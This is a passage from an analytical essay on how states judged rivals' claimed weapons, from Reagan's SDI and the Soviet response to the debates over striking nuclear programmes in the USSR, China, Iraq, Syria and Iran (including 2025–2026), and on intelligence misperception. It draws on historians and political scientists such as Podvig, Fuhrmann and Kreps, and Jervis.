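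On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly announced that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union. Nine days later the Soviet Union tested the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, before the speech, although *Are you really in a race* calls it part of the immediate response. The essay argues more persuasively that the speech humiliated Khrushchev, who had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin, and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later.

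### The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1989

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His administration formally set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in January 1984, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Impact of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative*. Its scientists studied ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of which would be based in space. Reagan was promising a technology that nobody had and that would cancel the Soviet nuclear deterrent if it worked. No earlier claim is as close to what some people now expect of AGI.

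Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, accused the United States of seeking the ability to strike first. The accusation made sense even if the shield was poor. A shield that could stop 500 warheads would be nearly useless against a Soviet attack with 8,000. But if the United States struck first and destroyed all but 500 Soviet warheads, the same shield could stop the whole retaliation. Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* that American intelligence officers reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defences.

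According to Westwick (2008) in *The strategic offense initiative*, Soviet leaders also feared that a laser strong enough to destroy a rising missile might strike the ground with almost no warning, a fear Americans mostly missed. In a letter to Reagan in June 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, described SDI as "a new strategic offensive weapon". A few weeks earlier, two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, had calculated that lasers designed for missile defence could burn down a city in minutes.

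The State Department asked a committee of the National Academy of Sciences about this. Its physicists replied in March 1986 that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones, so American negotiators could credibly deny any plan to use them. This did not answer Gorbachev, who had written to Reagan that states judge a weapon by its capabilities, not its owner's stated intentions.

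#### What the scientists thought

The Soviet commission that oversaw military industry asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess weapons of this kind. The group concluded that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Soviet scientists had already tried to build a laser that could destroy warheads, and their government had ended the project in 1978 after it failed. Their inference from that failure was correct, although Heisenberg had been wrong when he reasoned the same way in 1944. An American laser first destroyed a ballistic missile in flight in 2010, and it was mounted on an aircraft.

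Soviet scientists also argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a shield without matching it. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, leaving satellites less time to see and hit them. They could spin, so that a laser would not heat one spot for long. They could release decoys along with the warheads. Each measure would force the Americans to build a larger and more expensive system. In terms of the four judgements, the scientists doubted that the capability was close and that it would be decisive.

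Gorbachev heard this advice but did not decide quickly. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space science institute, later said, "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it."

#### What the Soviet Union paid for

Podvig worked from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, so his evidence on actual programmes is unusually good. Surprisingly little happened at first. In the third quarter of 1983 the military-industrial commission had about twenty meetings on its agenda, and none dealt with anything linked to Reagan's speech.

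The defence industry then saw an opportunity. On 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research programmes. D-20 covered ground-based missile defence, including the system around Moscow, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed its own shield, without committing to deploy one.

SK-1000, the Soviet response to SDI, was on paper as large as the American program, but most of its projects were older than SDI. Its designers included nearly every Soviet space project, even the Mir space station and the Buran shuttle, probably because funding was safer for projects presented as a response to SDI. The alarm over SDI was useful to the ministries whether or not they shared it. Most of the newer projects never got past the planning stage.

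The Soviet Union rushed work on Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites, and then pulled back. The project had begun in 1976 and still had no suitable laser in 1984. After the 1985 decision, the industry had to fly a spacecraft as early as 1986, even if it was only a mock-up. By the time it was ready, Gorbachev was trying to persuade Reagan to keep weapons tests out of space, and officials cancelled every experiment that might resemble one. The 80-ton craft was launched on 15 May 1987, but a guidance fault pointed it the wrong way and it fell into the Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

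The Soviet Union planned its cheaper response after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986. Two days after the summit, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, asked for proposals to defeat an American shield, and by the following summer the Soviet Union had two programmes. The first was to adapt Soviet missiles with faster-burning engines, heat-absorbing coatings and better decoys. Designers also studied giving one large missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would face eight targets early in the flight instead of one. The second programme, Kontseptsiya-R, concentrated on weapons for attacking the shield's satellites.

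By Soviet estimates, Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 overstates the savings, because SK-1000 included much of the ordinary space programme, and Podvig warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable. But the differences are so large that Kontseptsiya-R would still be cheaper even if the estimates were far off. The planners put none of the main missile countermeasures into service, because they had designed them for a shield that the Americans never built.

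Podvig describes no plan to attack the American programme while it was still in the laboratory. An attack would have risked nuclear war to stop a shield that Soviet scientists thought would take until 2000 and be easy to defeat. The Soviet Union's anti-satellite weapons kept open the option of attacking the shield later, once its satellites were in orbit.

#### What the alarm cost

The most harmful effect of believing in SDI may have been diplomatic. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons but withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. Westwick suggests that this summit, or the one at Geneva in 1985, might have ended very differently without the Soviet fear of space weapons.

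In early 1987 Gorbachev stopped linking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles to SDI, and he and Reagan signed the treaty in Washington that December. When Reagan told him there that the United States intended to deploy its shield, Gorbachev answered, "I think you're wasting money."

Many accounts credit the change to Andrei Sakharov, who returned from internal exile in December 1986 and argued publicly in February that the Soviet Union should stop linking arms treaties to SDI. Westwick doubts that one physicist changed the policy. Soviet negotiators kept linking SDI to the larger treaty on long-range weapons until 1989, and Gorbachev was still complaining about space weapons in May 1988. Podvig dates the effective retreat to 1987 and gives more weight to the countermeasure plans approved that summer, which made the leadership confident that it could cut missiles safely. The two accounts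 are compatible if Soviet leaders stopped fearing SDI in 1987 but kept objecting to it in negotiations for another two years.

#### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Some American writers argue that SDI won the Cold War by confronting the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not afford. According to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, makes the milder claim that it played some role.

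Podvig's documents count against the claim that SDI pushed the Soviet Union back to arms talks and strained its economy. The Soviet Union agreed to resume talks in November 1984, before its planners had seriously considered SDI's effects, and it returned with much the same positions it had held in 1983. Its response to SDI involved few new projects, so that response can hardly have strained the economy. Soviet officials did not discuss the burden of military spending prominently until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI.

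Budget papers are weaker evidence about fear of future costs, because a leader might end a competition over what its next decade would cost, and that worry would leave little trace in the accounts. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered large cuts on the condition that Reagan restrict SDI. This looks at least a little like a trade, although Podvig finds no sign that the Soviet Union considered trading its strategic forces for limits on SDI. Reagan refused, and the treaty came only after Gorbachev dropped the condition. On this evidence, SDI probably gave the Americans some leverage that they never used, and delayed an agreement.

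### Why belief led to building more often than bombing

None of the three governments that seriously overestimated a rival started a war over it. They may have been cautious about uncertain claims, but a simpler explanation is that by the late 1950s both superpowers could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which made attacking too dangerous however strongly leaders believed the claims. The exaggerated claims about Iraq in 2003 concerned a much weaker state, and the United States did invade. The four cases therefore give little reason to expect restraint from a strong government that overestimates a weak rival.

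The fusion grants and the Soviet ministries' programmes show that the size of a response was also a poor guide to how many people believed the claim. Anyone inferring a government's beliefs from its spending has to ask who was going to receive the money.

Building weapons in response was safer than bombing the rival, but it had lasting effects because few of these programmes ended when the fear did. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended, and the United States kept its Minuteman missiles after fear of a missile gap had passed. In 1987 a Soviet design bureau with no long-range missile of its own in development proposed a gliding warhead that could evade Reagan's planned missile shield. Engineers flew it in 1990 and again in 2004, long after the United States had abandoned the shield. Russia later deployed a version of it as Avangard, one of the weapons Putin presented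 in his 2018 speech.

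## When have states attacked a rival's programme, and when have they held back?

The governments that overestimated German, Soviet and American weapons mostly responded by building weapons of their own. Governments have also used force against nuclear programmes, attacking nuclear facilities sixteen times between 1942 and 2007. They considered attacks much more often than they carried them out, and the papers from some of those debates show what leaders believed about a rival's weapon when they decided not to attack.

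### The statistical evidence

The main statistical evidence is Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset of attacks and near-attacks from 1941 to 2000. They counted a case as a near-attack only if a leader or cabinet member authorised a strike that never took place, asked another country to help attack a third, or argued for a strike in private government discussions.

Excluding Iran, Fuhrmann lists ten pairs of countries in which one government, or some of its senior figures, considered attacking the other's nuclear plants but did not. Egypt planned in 1967 to destroy Israel's Dimona plant. In the 1970s the Soviet Union detected what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test and asked the United States to help attack a key plant there, but Washington did not agree.

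Peacetime attacks are much rarer than wartime ones. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted two since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Their count omits an American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 and the bombing of an Iraqi machine-tool plant in December 1998, presumably because both were part of the confrontation that followed the Gulf War.

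They found that a history of violent conflict is typically necessary before one state attacks another's nuclear plants. A government that has already fought its neighbour expects the neighbour's bomb to play a part in their next dispute. States are also much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country than a democracy, perhaps because nobody at home can restrain an autocrat. Every non-nuclear state whose plants came under attack had a non-democratic government, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also built the bomb or considered it. This may have depended more on the countries' enemies than on their form of government, since Egypt, Libya and Pakistan all considered attacking Israel or India, which were both democracies.

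The sixteen attacks came from only five conflicts, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Iraq was either the attacker or the target in every attack outside wartime Norway and Syria. Most of the attacks also took place during wars, which may explain the study's most surprising result, that the prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers. A state at war is already suffering whatever harm its enemy can do, so it risks much less by attacking a rival's programme than a state at peace does.

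An analysis published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of attack increases as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon, especially in territorial disputes. Once it has the weapon, the risk drops sharply, though not below that of states that never sought one. This fits Bas and Coe's finding that attacks are more common when a programme is near success, although the analysis covers militarised conflict in general, not only raids on nuclear plants.

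### The Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Almost as soon as the United States had the bomb, some Americans wanted to use force to stop other countries from getting it. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy an unfriendly state's ability to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in American military planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a powerful national ideal.

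The public argument over preventive war peaked in 1950, a year after the first Soviet test. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. Days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for making similar remarks to a reporter. Truman told the public that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators".

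US officials continued to consider preventive war in private. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote to the secretary of state that the burden of deterrence might one day force the country to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the government consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. Eisenhower rejected the idea, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war.

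The likely results of a war help explain this restraint. Disbelief cannot explain it, since almost no official doubted after September 1949 that the Soviet bomb was real. Holloway recounts that in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly, a committee of the Joint Chiefs concluded that even dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities would not be enough to win a war. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. A smaller attack on the atomic plants alone would have required knowing where they were, and American analysts knew very little about the programme.

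There were both moral and military objections to attacking, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. In 2003, when the target was weak, moral objections did not stop an American government from attacking.

### China, 1961–1964

President John F. Kennedy went further than Truman or Eisenhower in looking for ways to attack a particular programme, China's. According to Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, an adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Kennedy mused aloud about sending "kind of an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed such discussions as mere talk, but declassified files show real planning.

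In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the secretary of defense a study of ways to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. According to Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001), the options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, and the Chiefs thought joint action with Moscow was best. Kennedy's envoy raised the subject with Khrushchev that summer, without success. In September Bundy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the head of Taiwanese intelligence, agreed to look for ways to delay the Chinese programme, and the CIA studied dropping Taiwanese sabotage teams. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing. The large number of flights it required probably encouraged them to suggest studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

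#### The study that said little would change

While this planning went on, Robert Johnson, an official on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, studied what effects a Chinese bomb would have. In a first draft of more than 200 pages, he accepted that China would get the bomb and concluded that it would not change "the real relations of power" in Asia.

The argument started from the fact that American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States. China would invite its own destruction by using a nuclear weapon first, so it was very unlikely to do so unless the mainland was under serious attack. Its military policy had been cautious, and it probably wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack. Robert Johnson worried more about the political effects, because frightened neighbours might seek an accommodation with Beijing. The United States could counter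 this by reassuring them and keeping strong conventional forces in the region, as it was already doing.

The study impressed Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and a member of Bundy's staff pointed out that it left less reason to attack. Kennedy probably never saw it. In April 1964, after Kennedy's death, Robert Johnson finished a second study, on the attack itself. He concluded that destroying the plants completely from the air would take too many American flights. Taiwan's air force could not carry out a raid, and the United States could not convincingly hide its part in one. A Taiwanese team of 100 men could badly damage a plant but not destroy it. American intelligence might also have missed some of the targets, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would delay China's programme by only perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably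 rebuild underground.

In the threshold test, Robert Johnson's first study lowered d, the chance that the weapon would be decisive, and his second lowered s and raised C. He did not question p in either study.

American intelligence analysts had misjudged how China would make its bomb. They expected China to use plutonium from a reactor they believed was at Baotou, and on 26 August 1964 they estimated that this reactor could not supply enough for a test before 1965. But China's first bomb used enriched uranium. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts thought was behind schedule, had been producing suitable uranium since January. If saboteurs had destroyed Baotou that summer, the test would almost certainly still have gone ahead.

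#### Why President Johnson held back

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test happen rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of attacking if war broke out for other reasons, or of acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Johnson agreed the same day. Ten days later his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

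The political scientist Rachel Whitlark attributes the difference between Presidents Kennedy and Johnson to their beliefs about nuclear weapons in general. In the Carnegie Endowment's (2018) summary of her argument, Kennedy was pessimistic about living with new nuclear powers and so considered military options, while Johnson was more optimistic and ruled them out.

That is plausible, but the two presidents faced the choice in different circumstances. Kennedy never had to decide whether to attack, and he died before anyone had analysed the drawbacks in detail. President Johnson had that analysis available. He also faced an election within weeks against a more hawkish opponent, wanted to keep China out of the war in Vietnam, and had learned that Moscow would not help. Any of these could have led a president who shared Kennedy's fears to decide as Johnson did.

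Robert Johnson's assessment proved mostly correct. China announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and the only panic abroad was in Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack. The United States kept watching the programme and tried to slow it with trade controls. But George Rathjens, an American arms-control official, had objected in December 1964 that Robert Johnson gave too little weight to the effect on other countries. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, tested a nuclear device in 1974.

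### Pakistan and North Korea

Fuhrmann and Kreps's findings suggest that India had every reason to attack Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s. The two countries had fought three major wars, Pakistan was a military dictatorship, and its enrichment programme depended on one plant, at Kahuta. Indira Gandhi sought Israeli help in 1982 and 1984 and approved plans for a strike, and Rajiv Gandhi took up the idea again in 1986–87. India never attacked, partly because it feared that "the international community would condemn us". The risk of retaliation may also have deterred it, since Pakistani officials were considering strikes on Indian nuclear plants in 1984.

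The United States came close to war with North Korea in 1994. IAEA inspectors had found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants, and the country had announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The CIA thought it more likely than not that the North already had one or two bombs. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later wrote that American officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". But in May 1994, military commanders had told President Clinton that a war might cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first ninety days. North Korean artillery could also shell Seoul.

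In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. American officials had believed the warnings about North Korea as firmly as Israeli leaders had believed those about Osirak, but they expected a war to be so destructive that they accepted a deal, which delayed the bomb for some years.

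### Osirak, 1981

Osirak was an easier target. The reactor stood on one site, France had supplied it, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. Iranian aircraft had already bombed the reactor in September 1980, with little effect. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Libya wanted to bomb Dimona in revenge and asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help, but neither showed much interest.

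Scholars still disagree about whether the raid slowed Iraq down. It destroyed the centre of the Iraqi programme, and France refused to help rebuild it. But inspectors and French technicians had been watching Osirak, which made it hard to divert plutonium for a bomb. After the raid, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret uranium enrichment programme that outsiders knew little about.

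Israeli forecasts made at the time give a rough way to judge how long the 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. The head of military intelligence expected Iraq to have enough material for a bomb in five to ten years, or between 1986 and 1991. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, so on his forecast the raid delayed it by anything from nothing to about five years or more. If Prime Minister Begin's figure of one to two years was right, the delay was at least seven years. Nobody can settle this, because it depends on what Saddam would have done had the reactor survived.

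Raids seem to delay a programme most when the rival is still far from a bomb. Raids at that stage are also the hardest to justify legally, and the attacker has the least evidence that the rival intends to build one.

### Iraq, 2003

By 2003 Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme. American intelligence agencies had estimated in October 2002 that it was rebuilding one, but probably could not make a weapon until 2007 to 2009 unless it obtained fissile material abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq that November, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

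The invasion of Iraq would count as a mistaken war in a model such as Debs and Monteiro's. But in their basic model, states attack without proof because the target might be hiding something and nobody can check. In Iraq inspectors were checking, and their reports should have lowered the estimated probability that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. The invasion is hard to explain by the nuclear evidence alone, and the administration also cited chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and the nature of Saddam's government.

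During the same months, the United States had much stronger evidence of a weapons programme in North Korea than in Iraq. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. In April its diplomats told American officials that it had nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush invaded Iraq but responded to North Korea with talks that included its neighbours.

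### Syria, 2007

The Syrian reactor is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because two allies, the United States and Israel, looked at largely the same photographs and only Israel attacked. Both governments believed that the building was a reactor, but the Americans had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, and President George W. Bush did not consider that enough to justify a strike. Vice President Dick Cheney argued for one at a meeting, but nobody else there supported it.

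Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, needed less proof than Bush. Syria had fought Israel in several wars and shared a border with it, so even a modest chance of a Syrian bomb was intolerable to Israel. If Israel waited until Syria loaded the reactor with fuel, a strike could spread radioactive material. Bush would have been ordering an unprovoked attack four years after invading Iraq, with more than 150,000 American troops still in Iraq, which borders Syria, and his intelligence agencies' reputation badly damaged. L was therefore higher for Israel, and C was probably higher for the United States.

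Leaders' own beliefs may have mattered too. According to Georgia Tech, Whitlark argues that Israeli prime ministers have so much freedom in dealing with rivals' nuclear programmes that their personal beliefs heavily influence whether they use force. But comparing only two leaders cannot separate the effect of their beliefs from that of their countries' positions, and another American president might have made the same choice as Bush.

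Israel also worked to keep C low. It did not officially confirm the raid until 2018, and its public silence let Assad avoid admitting that there was anything to avenge. Few leaders condemned the raid. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more.

### Iran, 2009–2026

For most of two decades, Iran's enemies used sabotage rather than open attack. In 2009 and 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Assassins killed several nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and in 2020 killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons work. Iran blamed Israel. Sabotage fits the threshold test well because an attacker who can deny responsibility faces a low C and so needs only a modest p. It could also backfire. Days after an explosion cut the power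 at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to the 90% that weapons designers prefer.

In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an open attack on Iran less likely than press coverage suggested. Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Iran had spread its plants over many sites, might have hidden others, and had enough skilled people to rebuild what it lost. They also noted that the last two heads of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, did not think an Iranian bomb would threaten Israel's existence.

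#### June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the nuclear plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel, killing about thirty people, and at an American base in Qatar, where nobody died. A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

The attack on Iran did not follow a finding that it had decided to build a bomb. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. During the fighting the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to move towards a nuclear weapon. But Israel said it had new evidence that Iran was working on weapon parts, and President Donald Trump dismissed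 Gabbard's assessment and said Iran had been very close to a bomb.

Both sides had real evidence because they were answering different questions. Gabbard was describing Iran's intentions, while Israel's case rested largely on what Iran could do if those intentions changed. Iran's stock of 60% uranium had grown from about 275 kilograms in February to about 441 kilograms when the war began. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so Iran had enough for ten.

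Some of the obstacles Fuhrmann and Kreps listed in 2012 had also changed. Iran and Israel had fired missiles directly at each other in April and October 2024. Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had relied on to deter an attack, and Assad had fallen in December. These changes lowered C but gave no new evidence about whether Iran wanted a bomb. The number and depth of the sites had not changed, which helps explain why Israel wanted the American bombs.

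#### After the strikes

Within days, American officials disagreed about the damage. A leaked preliminary report from the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at months, the CIA's director said years, and the Pentagon later said one to two years.

The attacks also made it harder to find out what Iran had left. Inspectors had been measuring the uranium until the war, but a year later the IAEA still could not inspect the affected plants (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). Iran had not told the agency what had happened to the bombed sites or to the uranium stored there (Murphy, *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*, 2026). In late June 2026 Grossi insisted that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026).

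By then the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again. This time Iran's retaliation reached data centres in Gulf states. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reported that experts thought the main nuclear sites were badly damaged but that Iran might still have enough 60%-enriched uranium for up to ten bombs. In November the IAEA could not verify an underground plant or account for the 441 kilograms of uranium, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026). Trump was saying that no nuclear deal was needed, and Iranian officials were refusing to send the uranium abroad.

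After two rounds of bombing, the attackers know less about the uranium than they did before the first. If they fear a hidden stockpile, the loss of inspections may give them a reason to attack again on weaker evidence.

### What separates the spared from the attacked

The table lists the main peacetime decisions. The fourth column describes what leaders could reasonably fear at the time, which was sometimes worse than what happened.

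| Attacker and target | Belief in the programme | Earlier fighting between them | Feared reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Certain | Almost none | Loss of Western Europe, later nuclear attack | Spared |
| US and China, 1964 | Certain | Korean War | Attacks on Taiwan and US bases | Spared |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Certain of reactor, purpose disputed | Several wars | Limited | Attacked |
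| India and Pakistan, 1980s | Strong | Three wars | War, strikes on nuclear plants | Spared |
| US and North Korea, 1994 | Strong | Korean War | Hundreds of thousands of casualties | Spared |
| US and Iraq, 2003 | Strong but wrong | Gulf War | Limited | Attacked |
| US and Syria, 2007 | Certain of reactor, purpose doubted | Minor | War beside US troops in Iraq | Spared |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Strong | Several wars | War | Attacked |
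| Israel, US and Iran, 2025 | Certain of uranium, intent disputed | Missile exchanges in 2024 | Missiles, weakened allies | Attacked |

Leaders who attacked were no more certain that their rival had a weapons programme than leaders who held back. If anything, the evidence was weaker for the countries that were attacked. The United States was more certain about the Soviet Union, China and North Korea than about Iraq. But the table, like Fuhrmann and Kreps's collection, leaves out leaders who dismissed a report at once, so belief may still affect whether leaders consider an attack, even if it has little effect on whether they launch one.

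Hostility predicts attacks somewhat better. No state in the table attacked a country it had never fought before, which may be why Israel never made Algeria a target. But the United States had fought both China and North Korea, and India had fought Pakistan three times, yet neither attacked these rivals' programmes. A history of war seems close to necessary for an attack but far from sufficient.

The ease of destroying a programme also matters, but Pakistan's plant at Kahuta was as exposed as Iraq's Osirak reactor and was not attacked. Iran's plants were numerous and partly buried, and the United States and Israel bombed them anyway. In 2003 the United States dealt with not knowing where Iraq's sites were by occupying the country, which was possible only because Iraq's army was weak.

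The explanation that fits the most cases is the target's ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Pakistan could all have imposed heavy losses, and nobody attacked them. Iraq, which was attacked in 1981 and 2003, could do little in return. Iran came under open attack only after its allies and air defences had failed to protect it. This seems to contradict Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that retaliation does not deter, but their data combine attacks with cases where a state only seriously considered one, and mostly cover wars. Fear of retaliation may still stop governments from ordering strikes they have discussed.

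The risk of retaliation alone does not explain the Syrian case. The United States held back, although it could have absorbed any retaliation by Assad far more easily than Israel, which attacked. The size of the feared loss must therefore matter as well as the expected harm from retaliation, and Israel feared a much larger loss. Hindsight can also distort judgements about retaliation, because a country that has just lost a war always looks as if it had been too weak to retaliate. Researchers would therefore have to use estimates that officials wrote down before the decision, such as the casualty figures for Korea in 1994 or Hayden's warning that Assad would go to war.

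The Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to build nuclear arsenals, and so far none has used a nuclear weapon in war. On that record, the leaders who decided to live with those weapons were right and Kennedy's fear of the Chinese bomb was excessive, though a single nuclear war with any of the four would reverse that judgment.

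## What inside governments makes disbelief likely?

Research on intelligence services and leaders identifies several factors that might lead a government to dismiss a true warning before anyone proposes a response. Most of them can also lead a government to believe in a weapon that does not exist, so it matters when each factor causes disbelief and when it causes false belief.

### Old beliefs and new evidence

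Jervis (1968) argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that decision-makers tend to fit new information into theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident of the theory. He drew on an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit. People found the miscoloured cards harder to recognise and sometimes took them for normal ones.

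Jervis did not think the habit irrational. Many results that contradict a good theory turn out to be mistakes, and scientists who revised their theories every time would make no progress. But in 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had shifted, which seemed impossible. He crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second, and missed the chance to discover Neptune.

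Bayes' rule justifies some resistance, since a leader who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true should still doubt it after one weak report. Leaders err when their doubt about the claim makes them treat a good report as weak. Suppose two independent reports are each nine times as likely if the rival has the weapon as if it does not. They should raise the leader's belief from 10% to 50%, and then to 90%. If the leader finds the claim absurd and treats each report as only three times as likely if the rival has the weapon, belief rises to 25% and then to 50%. American analysts did something like this in 1947, when they played down the calcium shipments because they trusted the uranium surveys.

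An outsider can't easily tell who is making this error. According to Jervis, Churchill fitted Hitler's actions to a fixed view of Germany just as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view was correct.

The same habit produced a false positive in 2002. Saddam Hussein had used poison gas and pursued banned weapons before, so American analysts took his obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was still pursuing them. None of them proposed that he had given up the programmes. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) concludes that better analysis would have made the estimates less certain but would not have reversed them, because the true explanation fitted the evidence no better than the false one. The book examines only failures, as Jervis acknowledges, so it can't show that analysts who turn out to be right have fewer of these habits.

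### Expecting the rival to be sensible

Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival faces the same obstacles, or reasons the same way, as oneself. Heisenberg assumed that his rivals faced the same obstacles he did. Mirror-imaging probably also influenced American guesses about when the Soviets would build their first bomb. According to *Industrial Hubris* (Houghton, 2014), these included 1953, twenty years and never.

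American estimators misjudged Soviet reasoning in September 1962. They knew the Soviet Union was shipping air-defence missiles to Cuba. In an estimate that their chief, Sherman Kent, discusses in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, they said Moscow might be tempted to add bombers or submarines, but they thought nuclear missiles aimed at the United States much less likely. As far as they knew, the Soviet Union had not based such missiles abroad, and the risk seemed too great. By then, Soviet ships had already landed the first of these nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kent later explained that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make such a mistake".

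The analysts were arguably right that sending nuclear missiles was unwise, since Khrushchev withdrew them within weeks. The CIA's director, John McCone, had the same evidence as the analysts but expected the nuclear missiles, because he thought the air-defence missiles must be there to protect something.

After such surprises, critics often say that the analysts lacked imagination. Jervis agrees that this is often true, but points out that analysts can imagine endless dangers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, there were reports of Arab men at American flying schools. Jervis suggests that if the attackers had used chemical trucks instead, investigators would have found neglected reports about truck-driving schools. Analysts struggle to pick out a danger with no precedent from the many others they could worry about, and probably nobody has the job of watching for it.

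### Doubt that suits the doubter

A leader who would hate to act on a warning has a motive to doubt it. Jervis was wary of this explanation in 1968, because much of what looks like wishful thinking may be people seeing what they expect to see. The best evidence for it comes from cases in which believing the warning had clear drawbacks for the leader.

From 1985 the Pressler Amendment, an American law, barred most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. The United States was arming the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept issuing the certification through 1989. Bush refused in October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Pakistan may also have taken its last steps towards a bomb that year, so the timing does not prove that the earlier certifications were based on wishful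 thinking.

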